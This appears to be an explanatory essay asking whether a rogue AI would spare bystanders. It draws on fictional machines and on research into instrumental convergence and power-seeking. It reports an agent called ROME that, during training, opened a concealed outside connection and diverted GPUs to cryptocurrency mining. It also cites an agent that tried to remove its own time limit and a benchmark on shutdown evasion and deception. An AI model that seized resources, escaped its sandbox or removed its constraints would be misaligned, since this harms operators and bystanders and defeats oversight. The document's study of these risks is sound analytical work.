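# Whether a Rogue AI Would Leave Bystanders Alone

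## The argument that a machine with one enemy ignores everyone else

A rogue AI is an AI system that acts against the intentions of the people responsible for it, without another person directing it. Most discussion of rogue AI concerns the people who build such a system and may lose control of it, or humanity as a whole. A narrower question is what the system would do to bystanders, such as the citizens of a country that builds no advanced AI or a company whose computers have no connection with the system's task. Some science fiction suggests that bystanders could carry on much as before, because the machine is hostile only to its enemy, usually the people who made it or tried to destroy it.

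An AI's target is the person, group or thing its goal or plan is aimed at. A target need not be an enemy. If an AI is searching the seabed for a wreck, the wreck is its target. A bystander, or third party, is anyone who is neither the target nor the AI's developer or operator. Developers and operators are a separate group because they can correct the AI or switch it off, so it will have dealings with them whatever its goal is.

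A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps the agent achieve something else. When a woman buys a train ticket to visit her mother, the visit is roughly her final goal and the ticket is an instrumental one. Her plan involves the ticket clerk, even though the clerk is not part of her final goal. Similarly, an AI's final goal may have nothing to do with a group of people, while the steps it takes towards that goal still affect them.

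An agent can also have different attitudes to what happens to someone. It is hostile if it wants the person harmed, caring if it wants the person to fare well, and indifferent if it gives the person's fate no weight. Suppose an engineer is planning a road through a district where a family has its well. If she is hostile to the family, she bends the road to ruin the well. If she cares about them, she accepts the cost of a detour. If she is indifferent, she takes the cheapest route, whether or not it destroys the well. So even if the family learns that she is indifferent, they know very little about whether their well is safe until they see the route.

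### The geth

The fullest fictional case is the geth, a race of networked machines in *Mass Effect*, BioWare's video game series, launched in 2007. An alien people, the quarians, built the geth for labour and war about 300 years before the first game opens. A single geth program has roughly the intelligence of an animal, but nearby programs pool their processing power, and large groups reason and plan as well as any living species. The quarians had put in safeguards against self-awareness but kept extending the network so the geth could do harder work. In time the geth began to ask their makers questions, including whether they had souls. The quarians took this for a malfunction and ordered a general shutdown, but the geth fought back and won. The game's encyclopaedia, in an entry reproduced on Mass Effect Wiki, describes the quarians' actions as an attempt to exterminate the geth.

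Most quarians died in what the geth call the Morning War. The rest fled their home planet, Rannoch, in a fleet of salvaged ships, where their descendants still live. The geth did not come after them, although Game Rant recounts that both the refugees and many onlookers assumed they would. The geth stayed behind the Perseus Veil, a dark nebula far out along one of the galaxy's arms, rarely left it, and kept Rannoch in nearly pristine condition. For generations they left the galaxy's other species alone, despite having almost wiped out their own makers. Those species still cracked down on artificial intelligence by law, and they removed the quarian embassy from the Citadel, the seat of galactic government, as a penalty for creating the geth and then provoking them.

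In the first game, however, geth soldiers attack a human colony called Eden Prime and then several other planets, even though humans had no part in the Morning War. Their commander, Saren Arterius, is a renegade agent of another species and is under the influence of the Reapers, a far older race of machines. The player learns only in the second game that Saren's geth followers were a faction, which the other geth call the heretics. The Reapers had offered the geth a Reaper body into which all of them could upload themselves. The heretics accepted and fought for it, and the rest declined. In *Spoiler Warning S4E48*, a piece of games criticism, Young describes the heretics as having abandoned a live-and-let-live policy once they chose to advance their goals by force.

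In the third game, the quarians try to retake Rannoch, and the peaceable majority of geth, who had refused the Reapers' first offer, accept Reaper help in order to survive. The Reapers are invading the rest of the galaxy at the time, so the geth's conflict with the quarians leads them to ally with a threat to everyone else.

### Two shorter cases

The Asurans of the television series *Stargate Atlantis* keep to one enemy more strictly than the geth do, with far worse results for everyone else. They are human-shaped machines made of microscopic robots, and their makers, a vanished people called the Ancients, directed them to attack the Wraith and not to harm Ancients. The Wraith keep the humans of their galaxy as livestock and feed on their life-force. According to Stargate SG-1 Solutions, a fan-written encyclopaedia of the series, the Asurans followed both directives by engineering a virus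 that killed humans through brain aneurysms, so that the Wraith would starve. The Ancients bombarded the machines' planet and wrongly believed that they had destroyed all the Asurans.

In the fourth season (2007–08), an expedition from Earth raids the planet for a power source, finds a dormant order to attack the Wraith in the Asurans' code, and reactivates it. The Asurans go to war with the Wraith. Some episodes later they begin to exterminate human worlds, again to cut off the Wraith's food supply. By the middle of the season whole human populations are gone, according to SQPN's *Be All My Sins Remember'd (SGA)*, a podcast page about the episode that ends the war. In that episode the expedition allies with the Wraith, even though they eat humans, because the Asurans have become the more urgent danger, and destroys the Asurans with the help of seven Wraith ships.

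The machine in *Star Trek IV: The Voyage Home* (1986) has no enemy. In the year 2286, a probe approaches Earth, transmitting a signal that nobody can interpret and draining the power of every ship it passes. From orbit, it knocks out the planet's power grid and raises storms that blot out the sun. The signal turns out to match the song of humpback whales, which by then are extinct. The heroes travel back to 1986, fetch two whales and release them into San Francisco Bay. The whales answer, and the probe reverses its effects on Earth and leaves. It is unclear whether the probe is an artificial intelligence, or whether it is a rogue one, since nobody learns what its builders intended. The film is relevant here because the probe nearly destroys human civilisation while trying to contact another species.

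### The bystander argument

The reassuring reading of the geth can be set out as an argument with four premises:

1. The AI's final goal concerns only its target.
2. Pursuing that goal requires nothing that bystanders own or live on.
3. The AI has no reason to treat bystanders as obstacles or dangers.
4. Its methods harm only the target.

Therefore bystanders are safe from it.

In conversation, people usually state only premise 1 and the conclusion. But premise 1 rules out only harm that the AI wants for its own sake. The AI could also harm people because they have something it can use, because they stand in its way or look as if they might, or because they are nearby when it acts. Premises 2, 3 and 4 are meant to rule out those possibilities.

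Premise 4 should be read narrowly, as a claim about spillover, meaning harm to bystanders from actions directed at something else. It covers the neighbours of a bombed building. People whom the AI attacks on purpose because they are in its way fall under premise 3 instead. Read at its broadest, as the claim that the AI's methods harm only the target, premise 4 would establish by definition that no bystander is harmed. It would then beg the question and make the other three premises redundant.

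The argument is attractive because it doesn't require the AI to care about bystanders. An AI that cared about them would have a reason to avoid hurting them even if they owned something useful or stood too close to the target, though it might still blunder or care more about something else. Without that motive, the argument relies on circumstances, and all four of its premises must be true at once. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, independently of the rest, all four would hold only about 41 per cent of the time. These figures are illustrative, and independence is a doubtful assumption, because an AI with a large task and a great deal of power could easily need other people's property, meet resistance over it and cause damage along the way.

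The objection also has limits, because a premise can be false without bystanders suffering. An AI that needs a neighbour's iron ore might buy it, which would make premise 2 false but leave the neighbour richer. Showing that a premise is false removes a reason to think bystanders are safe, but how much danger they face depends on what the AI can do and what else restrains it.

The stories divide over the premises as follows.

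| | (1) Final goal leaves bystanders out | (2) Needs nothing of theirs | (3) No reason to see them as obstacles or dangers | (4) No spillover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geth, for generations after the Morning War | Kept | Kept | Kept, while nobody threatens them | Kept |
| Geth heretics | Kept | Broken | Broken | Not at issue |
| Asurans | Kept | Kept | Broken | Not at issue |
| Probe in *Star Trek IV* | Kept | Kept | Kept | Broken |

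Premise 1 holds in every row, and bystanders suffer in three of the four. None of these machines has the final goal of harming its victims. The heretics want a better body and a future for their kind. To secure that future, they serve in Saren's war and attack other people's planets. Inhabitants who resist also become obstacles.

The Asurans are the most instructive of the four because their conduct towards humans looks like hatred but is purely instrumental. They deliberately kill whole human populations because the Wraith, the enemy they were ordered to fight, feed on humans. If the Wraith ate something else, that order would give the Asurans no reason to harm people. The case could also be classed under premise 2, since the plan makes use of human deaths, but under either premise it shows that an agent can be indifferent to people in its final goals and still acquire a strong reason to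 kill them. The Ancients wrote a prohibition on harming Ancients into the Asurans' instructions. Humans had no such protection, and the absence of any quarrel between them and the Asurans did not make up for it.

The top row, which supports the argument, is less secure than it looks. It assumes the geth had nothing to fear from their neighbours, but by then those neighbours were systematically repressing machine minds by law. The geth had as much reason to see a threat in that as the quarians had once had to see one in the geth. How many people a machine leaves alone also depends a good deal on how broadly its enemy is defined, and the row supports the argument only if all quarians count as one party. A flashback in the third game shows that some quarians opposed the attack on the geth, yet the war killed most of the quarian population. The dissenters count as makers if the whole species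 does, but many of them may have had no part in building the geth or attacking them.

That line also makes it easy to rescue the argument from any counterexample by calling whoever gets hurt a target. A defender could say that the heretics planned to attack Eden Prime, so its colonists were targets and the argument never implied they would be safe. This makes the conclusion true by definition, but useless to people who want to know beforehand whether they are in danger. The day before the attack, the colonists had every reason to think they were bystanders to an old war between the geth and the quarians. For the argument to be useful, its defenders have to settle the list of targets before they know which plan the AI will adopt.

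The four premises describe the machine as it is now, but the argument also needs them to stay true. The geth satisfied all four for generations before some of them accepted the Reapers' offer, and nothing the colonists did caused that. A long record of leaving bystanders alone is some evidence of a machine's present goals and needs, but weaker evidence of what it will do when someone offers it a bargain or its old enemy returns with a fleet.

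### What fiction can and cannot settle

A story can legitimately show that a conclusion does not follow, and philosophers often use invented cases this way. Any coherent case in which an AI has no interest in bystanders but still harms them refutes the claim that such an AI must be harmless to them, even if the case is invented. The *Star Trek* probe is a case like this for premises 1 to 3 taken together. It has no designs on humanity, takes nothing from Earth and gives no sign of regarding anyone there as a threat, but it still wrecks the planet.

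The stories are not evidence for or against the premises being likely to be true of a real system. Their outcomes were sensible decisions about entertainment, unconstrained by how artificial agents behave. Leonard Nimoy, who directed *Star Trek IV*, wanted a film with no clear-cut villain, so the probe means no harm. The Asurans' war on the Wraith begins in an episode whose writer had been wanting to do a heist. BioWare had intended to sideline the geth after the first game but kept them because players liked them, and the second game revealed that most geth had never been the player's enemy.

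In *Mass Effect 3*, the player decides how the war between the geth and the quarians ends, so anyone who cites the geth as a precedent has to specify which ending they mean. The player can side with either people, in which case the other apparently dies out, or can broker a peace if earlier choices have made one possible. According to figures BioWare published in March 2013, 37 per cent of players had sided with the geth, 27 per cent had sided with the quarians, and 36 per cent had arranged a truce.

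Evidence about the premises has to come from the theory of how goal-directed systems behave and from the record of real AI agents, some of which broke into outside organisations' systems in 2026. The long-standing thesis of instrumental convergence bears on premise 2. According to this thesis, agents with very different final goals all have reason to acquire resources, and many of those resources already belong to somebody.

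## Whether almost any goal gives a reason to gather resources

Premise 2 of the bystander argument is that the AI can pursue its goal without anything that bystanders own or live on. Plenty of goals seem to satisfy this premise, but it may fail even for a goal as narrow as proving a theorem. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), by Turner, Smith and colleagues, recounts an example from Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research. In it, an AI with the task of proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture in mathematics, might rationally turn the planet and everyone on it into computing equipment. The AI could work on the proof with one computer and some electricity, but more computers would make a proof more likely, and even a distant fishing village that it has no interest in contains matter that could become computers.

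### The thesis and its standard example

In 2008, Stephen Omohundro argued that all advanced AI systems would probably share several "basic drives", meaning tendencies that a system will have unless somebody explicitly counteracts them. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, credits him with the idea but avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an urge like hunger. People file tax returns, for example, because not filing would cause trouble that gets in the way of most other things they want, though hardly anyone has a drive to file.

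Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things because these raise the chance of achieving a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. His candidates are survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can usually do more to achieve it if the agent survives. Similarly, whatever an agent is trying to build, prove or prevent, it can usually get further with more energy, materials and computing power. Philosophers dispute some of the other candidates. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, for example, argues that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals. If that is right, the argument about resources, the one that bears on premise 2, is largely unaffected.

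Bostrom pairs this thesis with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. If that is true, we can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent AI to work out that it ought to be kind. If both theses are true, an AI could have almost any goal and still have a reason to want what other people have.

The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible, everywhere it can ever reach. It starts with the wire in its factory. When the wire runs out, it needs steel, and then ore, energy and land, much of which people already own. One more tonne of iron always means more paperclips, so the AI never has enough. The example depends heavily on the goal being open-ended, with no limit in amount, time or place. An AI whose goal was to make forty paperclips would have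 far less use for the world's iron, though how much less is a difficult question.

Bostrom stated the implication for people more bluntly in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* quotes a passage from it about an AI whose only goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Bostrom argues that in many situations even this AI would have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and eliminate potential threats. He writes that human beings might be threats and are certainly physical resources, and he makes no exception for people who have no conflict with the AI.

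These arguments are informal. It is unclear how wide a "wide range" of goals has to be, or what it takes for something to further a goal. Sharadin points out in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it is to promote a goal. Several researchers have tried to define the loose terms precisely and prove results using those definitions.

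### Keeping options open

Turner and colleagues use a standard model from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. The model, a Markov decision process, has a finite set of states. At each step the agent takes an action and moves to a new state, which may depend partly on chance. Each state carries a reward, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 sets how much the agent values later rewards compared with earlier ones. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy collects as much discounted reward as possible.

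The reward function, which assigns a reward to each state, plays the part of the agent's final goal. Turner and colleagues leave it open. They hold the environment fixed, vary the reward function and ask which actions come out optimal for most of the possibilities. Their measure of power follows the same idea. A state gives the agent power to the extent that it could do well from there whatever its rewards turned out to be:

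POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V\*(s, γ) is the highest discounted reward the agent can expect if it starts in state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent has no control over where it starts. E is the average over a range of reward functions, and the factor in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

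Suppose the reward in every state is a random number between 0 and 1. A state the agent can never leave has a POWER of 1/2, the average of a single draw. If the agent can choose which of two states to stay in, POWER is 2/3, the average of the larger of two draws. For n states it is n/(n + 1). So a second option adds about 0.17, while the hundredth adds about 0.0001. On this measure, another option always helps, but it helps very little when the agent already has many.

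The theorem relies on counting. For example, a robot might be at a fork in a corridor, where one way leads to permanent shutdown and the other leads to two rooms, either of which it can stay in indefinitely. Its goal is to maximize its average reward in the long run. Three different rewards, such as 3, 2 and 1, can be distributed among the shutdown state and the two rooms in six ways. Shutdown gets the highest reward in two of these cases and a room gets it in the other four, so staying switched on is optimal in four cases out of six. With a thousand rooms, shutdown would be optimal in one case in 1,001.

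To put this more generally, let L and M be two sets of long-run outcomes that the agent can reach. Suppose that relabelling the states can turn M into part of L, and that neither set shares states with any other outcome worth considering. Then

P(L is optimal) ≥<sub>most</sub> P(M is optimal)

The symbol ≥<sub>most</sub> means that if we start with any probability distribution over reward functions and swap the rewards between states in every possible way, at least as many of the resulting distributions make L more likely to be optimal as make M more likely. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with the video game Pac-Man. If moving left means that a ghost kills the player at once, most reward functions, including many nothing like the game's real scoring, favour moving right because a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes.

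The theory makes the strong assumptions that the agent sees the whole state of its environment and acts optimally, and that the environment has the required symmetry. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that learned policies are rarely optimal in complicated settings, although they expect their main conclusions to generalise. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies in a later chapter. In some environments, seeking power is also suboptimal for most reward functions. This can happen because POWER is an average, so a few goals that benefit enormously can raise it, whereas a count of the goals that favour seeking power weights every reward function equally.

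The theorem's most important limitation for bystanders is that it covers only one agent's options and includes no property or owners. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents when γ is close to 1, and they say they do not yet formally understand when seeking power disempowers others. The theorem most directly supports a tendency to avoid shutdown, which matters chiefly to whoever controls the off switch, normally the operator.

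Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, doubts that counting states can support even this much. He replaces the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely around Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there, so designers could apparently make a dangerous AI safe by telling it about Dreamland. The natural objection is that a sensible agent would value the sheep-counting states similarly because they are much alike, but this relies on an assumption about what the agent cares about rather than on counting states.

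Thorstad also objects that swapping an agent's rewards tells us little about how that agent was likely to turn out. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone could have those two values swapped, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have become that person. Similarly, an AI that developers have trained on human writing and human feedback doesn't have randomly chosen goals.

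The best reply, I suspect most defenders would say, is that the counting argument need only apply to whatever training leaves unsettled.

 

Developers may train an AI thoroughly on how to treat its users and hardly at all on how to treat the owner of a distant quarry. Its attitude to the quarry owner would then be closer to a random draw than its attitude to the users is. This could plausibly leave bystanders less protected than users, but the argument relies on a claim about training that is not part of the theorem.

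### When options can be ranked by power

*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) assumes less about goals and environments. The agent moves through a decision tree, where some forks are choices and others are decided by chance, until it reaches one of finitely many outcomes. Each strategy produces a lottery, which is a probability for each outcome, so the agent's position in the tree determines which lotteries it can choose from. A utility function assigns every outcome a number between 0 and 1, and the agent picks the lottery with the highest expected utility.

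To represent ignorance about what the agent wants, Tarsney generates its utility function at random, subject to three conditions. Swapping the utilities of different outcomes must leave the probability distribution unchanged, so that no outcome is favored in advance. Every region of possible utility functions must have a nonzero probability. And the probability that the agent values all outcomes equally must be zero, since such an agent would have no goals.

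He then distinguishes three grades of instrumental convergence. Suppose a random agent must choose between two positions, and some ranking puts one above the other. The ranking is weakly convergent if the agent is always at least as likely to choose the higher position as the lower one, strictly convergent if it is always more likely to choose the higher one, and absolutely convergent if it chooses the higher one with probability 1. The condition for each grade must hold for every way of generating utilities that meets the three conditions.

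Power, for Tarsney, is access to a wider range of lotteries. He offers four ways of making "wider" precise.

| Version of power | Position X gives more power than position Y if | Grade of convergence |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | X offers every lottery that Y offers, and more | Strict |
| Interiority | Y's lotteries all lie strictly inside X's set, so that X extends them in every direction | Absolute |
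| Permuted inclusion | X would include Y's lotteries, and more, after some relabelling of the outcomes | Weak |
| Permuted interiority | Y's lotteries would lie strictly inside X's set after some relabelling | Strict |

If the lotteries available at Y lie in the interior of the set available at X, an agent will prefer X unless it likes all outcomes equally. At X, it can improve on its favourite lottery from Y by moving a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It would even accept a small risk of a bad outcome to reach X. Tarsney suggests that money, energy and computing power can give an agent this sort of advantage because they help with whatever it is trying to do, although he grants that this involves a good deal of idealisation.

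The relabelled versions allow more comparisons but predict less. A guest who can choose between two restaurants has more power than one whose host will toss a coin to pick between two other restaurants. But she may still prefer the coin toss if she likes both of those other restaurants better.

In most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Tarsney proves that no ranking can cover all such choices and remain convergent. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. At position A, the agent can rule out any one outcome and gets an equal chance of each of the other nine. At position B, it can give one outcome of its choice a 25 per cent chance, and the other nine have about 8.3 per cent each. The table shows the expected utilities for two agents.

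| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants protection against the one outcome it dislikes, so it chooses A. The hard-to-please agent wants the best chance of the one outcome it likes, so it chooses B. Nobody can predict which position a random agent will prefer without knowing more about how its goals came about. So someone who knows only that an AI wants "power" often can't tell what it will do next.

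An agent's behavior is easier to predict when it has a chance of absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position can be better for it. Perfect control is unrealistic, but near-absolute power is nearly as attractive. An agent might still pass it up if its prospects were already very good or if the attempt required too great a sacrifice. But in a world like the present one, even the most powerful people can't hope for anything close to absolute power, and pursuing power usually carries risks and rules out other things worth having. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little help in predicting how an AI would behave in such a world.

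The theory predicts best when an AI could plausibly achieve a takeover, in which misaligned AI systems seize effectively all power from humans. This is bad news for bystanders in one respect, because that power would include power over people like those in the fishing village. For an AI with more modest prospects, the theory gives little reason to think the village is either in danger or safe.

Someone can have power over an outcome without anyone else losing by it, however. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so deferential that any of them could get any topping by asking, so each has absolute power over the pizza. Power becomes at least partly a contest when people want different things and won't give way. The villagers presumably want to keep their harbour, so if an AI needs it for something else, their interests conflict even though the AI bears them no ill will.

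### From usefulness to pursuit

Bostrom infers that many agents are likely to pursue resources because resources would be useful to them. Gallow and Thorstad both think the argument goes wrong at this step. Thorstad calls the claim about usefulness Goal Realization and the claim about behaviour Goal Pursuit.

Gallow observes that being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is very unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take time he values more than the money and would probably fail. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on what it takes to get, the chance of success, and what else one could be doing. He also imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible. Stopping to gather resources or improve its own mind would delay the delivery.

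Gallow tests the thesis with decision theory. He supposes that an AI's desires are drawn at random from all possible desires, and asks whether the AI is more likely than chance to choose certain kinds of action. He finds three biases: towards actions that leave less to chance, towards keeping its present desires, and towards actions that give it more choices later. He finds no general bias towards acquiring resources. Having more choices later may sometimes coincide with having more resources, but the two are different. Thorstad, drawing on Gallow's work, notes that disempowering humanity might even reduce the AI's later choices, since it could leave the AI with fewer agents to interact with.

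Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Tarsney shows that agents prefer a position that is better for every purpose, and Gallow emphasises that getting into such a position usually requires giving something up. Both could be right about an AI that would accept a power station if it were given one but wouldn't fight a war to get one.

One good reply to Gallow concerns costs. Some people say that a superintelligent AI could acquire resources at little cost. Gallow answers that this assumes something about the AI's desires, because a cost is something an agent doesn't want. That is only partly true. How much an agent minds losing an hour depends on its desires, but how many hours a job takes and how likely it is to fail depend largely on its abilities. An AI that could take over a data centre in a minute, with little chance of failure, would have far less reason to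 hold back than Gallow has for not trying to become a billionaire.

The other reply is that an AI can be worth worrying about even if it is no more likely than chance to seize resources. Suppose an AI has ten options, one of which is to seize a town's reservoir, and it is equally likely to choose each of them. The AI would show no bias by Gallow's test, but the town would face a 10 per cent chance of losing its water. Tarsney similarly thinks that a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent AI seeking power would be more than enough to worry about.

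Thorstad adds a third and much stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain things so far that success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks that the argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI needs this claim and that the argument's leading defenders have not established it. His main reason is that agents have many values at once. Money would help him with many of his goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly argue that a state that seeks power need not obliterate all its competitors, since it may give at least modest weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

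Thorstad thinks current language models support his view. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, imagined a superintelligent AI that gives everyone tumours so it can test cancer treatments as fast as possible. Thorstad asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was superintelligent and aimed only to cure cancer quickly. It suggested sensible strategies, and when he asked whether it would infect people with tumours, it refused and gave moral reasons. This is decent evidence that a model can recognise an absurd reading of its instructions, but weaker evidence about how a model will act over a long task when nobody has asked it the moral question.

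The point about many values is a good one, but it does not help the bystander argument. Thorstad leaves the bank alone because some of his values concern other people. An indifferent AI could have a hundred values that give no weight to bystanders. It might want paperclips, staples and a tidy warehouse, and balance these against one another, yet have no reason to leave the bank's money where it is. Having many values protects bystanders if at least one of them favours bystanders, or favours something that happens to protect them, such as obeying the law. But then the bystanders' safety depends on what the AI cares about, and the bystander argument was meant not to rely on that.

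An AI could also harm bystanders without going as far as Catastrophic Goal Pursuit describes. An AI that drains one country's power grid, or takes over one company's servers, hasn't disempowered humanity. So Thorstad could be right that nobody has shown AI is likely to end human control of the world, and premise 2 could still be false for a great many people. For them, the relevant claim is that an AI would pursue resources far enough to take some that they depend on, which is stronger than Goal Pursuit but weaker than Catastrophic Goal Pursuit. Neither the theorems nor the objections settle how likely that is.

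### What trained models have done

*Let It Flow* (2025), a paper by the developers of the AI agent ROME, describes a striking case of an AI gathering resources without being asked. The developers, a joint team connected with the Chinese company Alibaba, built ROME for programming and similar tasks and were training it by reinforcement learning. It could run code and use software tools inside a sandbox, an enclosed environment meant to keep its actions away from other systems. Early one morning, Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged a burst of security violations from the training servers. The alerts included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that looked like cryptocurrency mining, which uses computing power to earn digital money.

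The developers at first suspected a configuration error or an outside intruder. But the violations recurred at irregular intervals across several training runs. The developers compared the times of the alerts with their training records and found that the suspicious traffic coincided with episodes in which ROME was calling tools and running code. The logs showed that the model had started the actions responsible. In one case it opened a concealed connection to an outside address. It also diverted graphics processors, the chips used for training, to mining cryptocurrency. According to the developers, no prompt had asked for any of this and the tasks did not require it.

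The report is hard to dismiss because a security system raised the alarm before anyone was looking for this behaviour, and the same pattern appeared in more than one run. But the developers don't say how many incidents there were or establish why ROME did it. They call the actions "instrumental side effects", but if the tasks didn't require mining, it is unclear what the money was instrumental to. ROME may have had some further use for it, or it may have picked up mining from code in its training data and started doing it while trying things out, without a plan. Instrumental convergence would explain the mining only if ROME had a further use for the money. In either case, the processors belonged to the operation that was training ROME, so the mining itself took resources from the AI's operators rather than from bystanders.

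*Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson, 2026), a newer study, measures what models write when a scenario invites this sort of behaviour. It tests OLMo-3-7B-Think, a small reasoning model whose developers released copies from successive stages of its training. The test is InstrumentalEval, a set of 76 tasks about evading shutdown, hacking, self-copying, hiding unwanted behaviour, pretending to be aligned and deceiving people. Another model, GPT-4o, scored each answer from 0 to 1 for the kind of reasoning expected under instrumental convergence, and scores of 0.5 or more counted as positive.

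The researchers tested 16 versions of the model. The first had learned from example answers. The next had also learned from pairs of better and worse answers. The rest came from successive points in a final stage of reinforcement learning, in which the model earned rewards for correct answers to problems that a program could check, such as math problems.

| Stage of training | Positive answers | 95 per cent confidence interval |
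|---|---|---|
| After example answers | 25.0% | 15.8–35.5% |
| After comparisons of answers | 38.2% | 27.6–48.7% |
| Reinforcement learning, step 200 | 46.1% | 34.2–57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, final version | 11.8% | 5.3–19.7% |

The rate peaked early and ended below where it had started, which is evidence against the idea that optimising a model against a reward steadily makes it more inclined to seek power. Between the earliest and the final version, 13 tasks changed from positive to negative and only three changed the other way. The rate for a larger version of the model, tested only at the beginning and end, also fell, from 35.5 to 22.4 per cent.

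The exact figures are less reliable than the overall pattern. When Alparslan and colleagues had a second model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, score the same answers, the two judges agreed on 69 per cent of them on average, and on only 55 per cent at the step-200 peak. The study also limited the length of answers, and reasoning models often write more as this sort of training goes on. Some later answers may therefore have scored low because they were cut off, although that is speculation. The type of training may also matter, because a model rewarded for solving self-contained mathematical problems has little to gain from seizing anything. Alparslan and colleagues suggest that such training may not create the open-ended pressure towards power that broader reinforcement learning could.

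Neither study tests premise 2 directly. None of InstrumentalEval's six categories is about gathering resources as such, and the benchmark scores text rather than actions. ROME did act, but nobody had set up a comparison that would show why. A better test would give an agent a long task, leave somebody else's computing power or money within reach, and vary how much those resources would help. It would be evidence of instrumental reasoning if the agent took more when they were more useful, whereas a bad habit would be the more likely explanation if it took the same amount regardless.

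### Whose resources the AI would take

Even if an AI has a reason to want more resources, it still needs a reason to take them from a particular bystander, since it might be able to buy them or find them somewhere that nobody owns. If it is indifferent to bystanders, it may trade with one and rob another.

Suppose a data centre is worth 100 units to the AI. If the AI tried to seize it, it would succeed with probability p and lose C units to effort and retaliation, so its expected gain would be 100p − C. It could also rent the data centre for 25, a gain of 75. If p is 0.9 and C is 30, seizing the data centre yields only 60, so the AI rents. If the owner's defences weaken and C falls to 5, seizing it yields 85, so the AI seizes it. The AI's attitude to the owner is the same in both cases. Harm to the owner affects the decision only if it raises C, for instance because the owner has powerful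 friends.

So the bystanders most exposed to this kind of harm are those who hold something widely useful and can't easily defend it. A firm with thousands of processors and poor security is at more risk than a monastery on a mountain, at least while the AI mainly needs computers. But an AI whose needs kept growing would use up the easiest sources first, and could eventually want the mountain for its minerals or as a site for a power station.

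An AI may also have a reason to take what bystanders own even if it has no present use for it. Money and energy are valuable partly because an agent can acquire them before it knows what it will need them for, so an AI that expects surprises has a reason to build up a reserve. How large a reserve it would want, and whether it would ever stop adding to it, depends on whether its goal can be completed.

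## How limited a goal must be before others are safe

Premise 1 of the bystander argument is that the AI's final goal concerns only its target. Suppose a navy builds an AI to fight one hostile submarine, and the AI ignores an order to stop but keeps the goal. Premise 1 is true of this AI, because its final goal concerns only the submarine. But a fisherman's safety would still depend on how certain the AI needs to be that the submarine is finished, how long it will guard against the submarine's return, and whether it is willing to mine the harbour.

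### Four ways a goal can be narrow

A goal can be limited in subject, so that it concerns only one ship or one kind of object. It can be limited in amount, so that at some point the AI has done enough, or in duration, so that nothing after a certain date matters to the AI. It can also restrict the means, for example by ruling out theft. A goal may have any combination of these limits.

| Goal | Subject | Amount | Duration | Means |
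|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make as many paperclips as possible | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Make as sure as possible that the submarine never threatens us again | Limited | Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Win as many chess games as possible by midnight | Limited | Unlimited | Limited | Unlimited |
| Make forty paperclips by noon, using only the wire on this bench | Limited | Limited | Limited | Limited |

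The goals in the first two rows are limited only in subject. The paperclip maximiser cares about only one kind of object, which is about as narrow in subject as a goal can be. A goal that names one enemy is limited in the same way. There may be only one submarine to sink, but the AI can always become a little more certain that it has sunk it, and a damaged submarine can be repaired.

A limit on how an AI pursues its goal protects bystanders most reliably when the limit is part of the goal. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) grades agents by how much they can change their surroundings, so an agent with few available actions gets a low grade. Such an agent may be safe for bystanders, but if its goal requires something the restriction prevents, it has a reason to get around the restriction. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) describes an AI research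 assistant that faced a strict time limit and tried to rewrite the code to remove it instead of completing the task. An AI whose goal included finishing by the original deadline would gain nothing by removing the limit.

### Goals with no finishing line

Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, distinguish open-ended goals, such as maximising pleasure, from closed-ended ones, such as having fun tonight. A goal is bounded if the AI can achieve it fully, after which further resources add nothing. Having fun tonight has a deadline but no clear maximum, so it is not obviously bounded.

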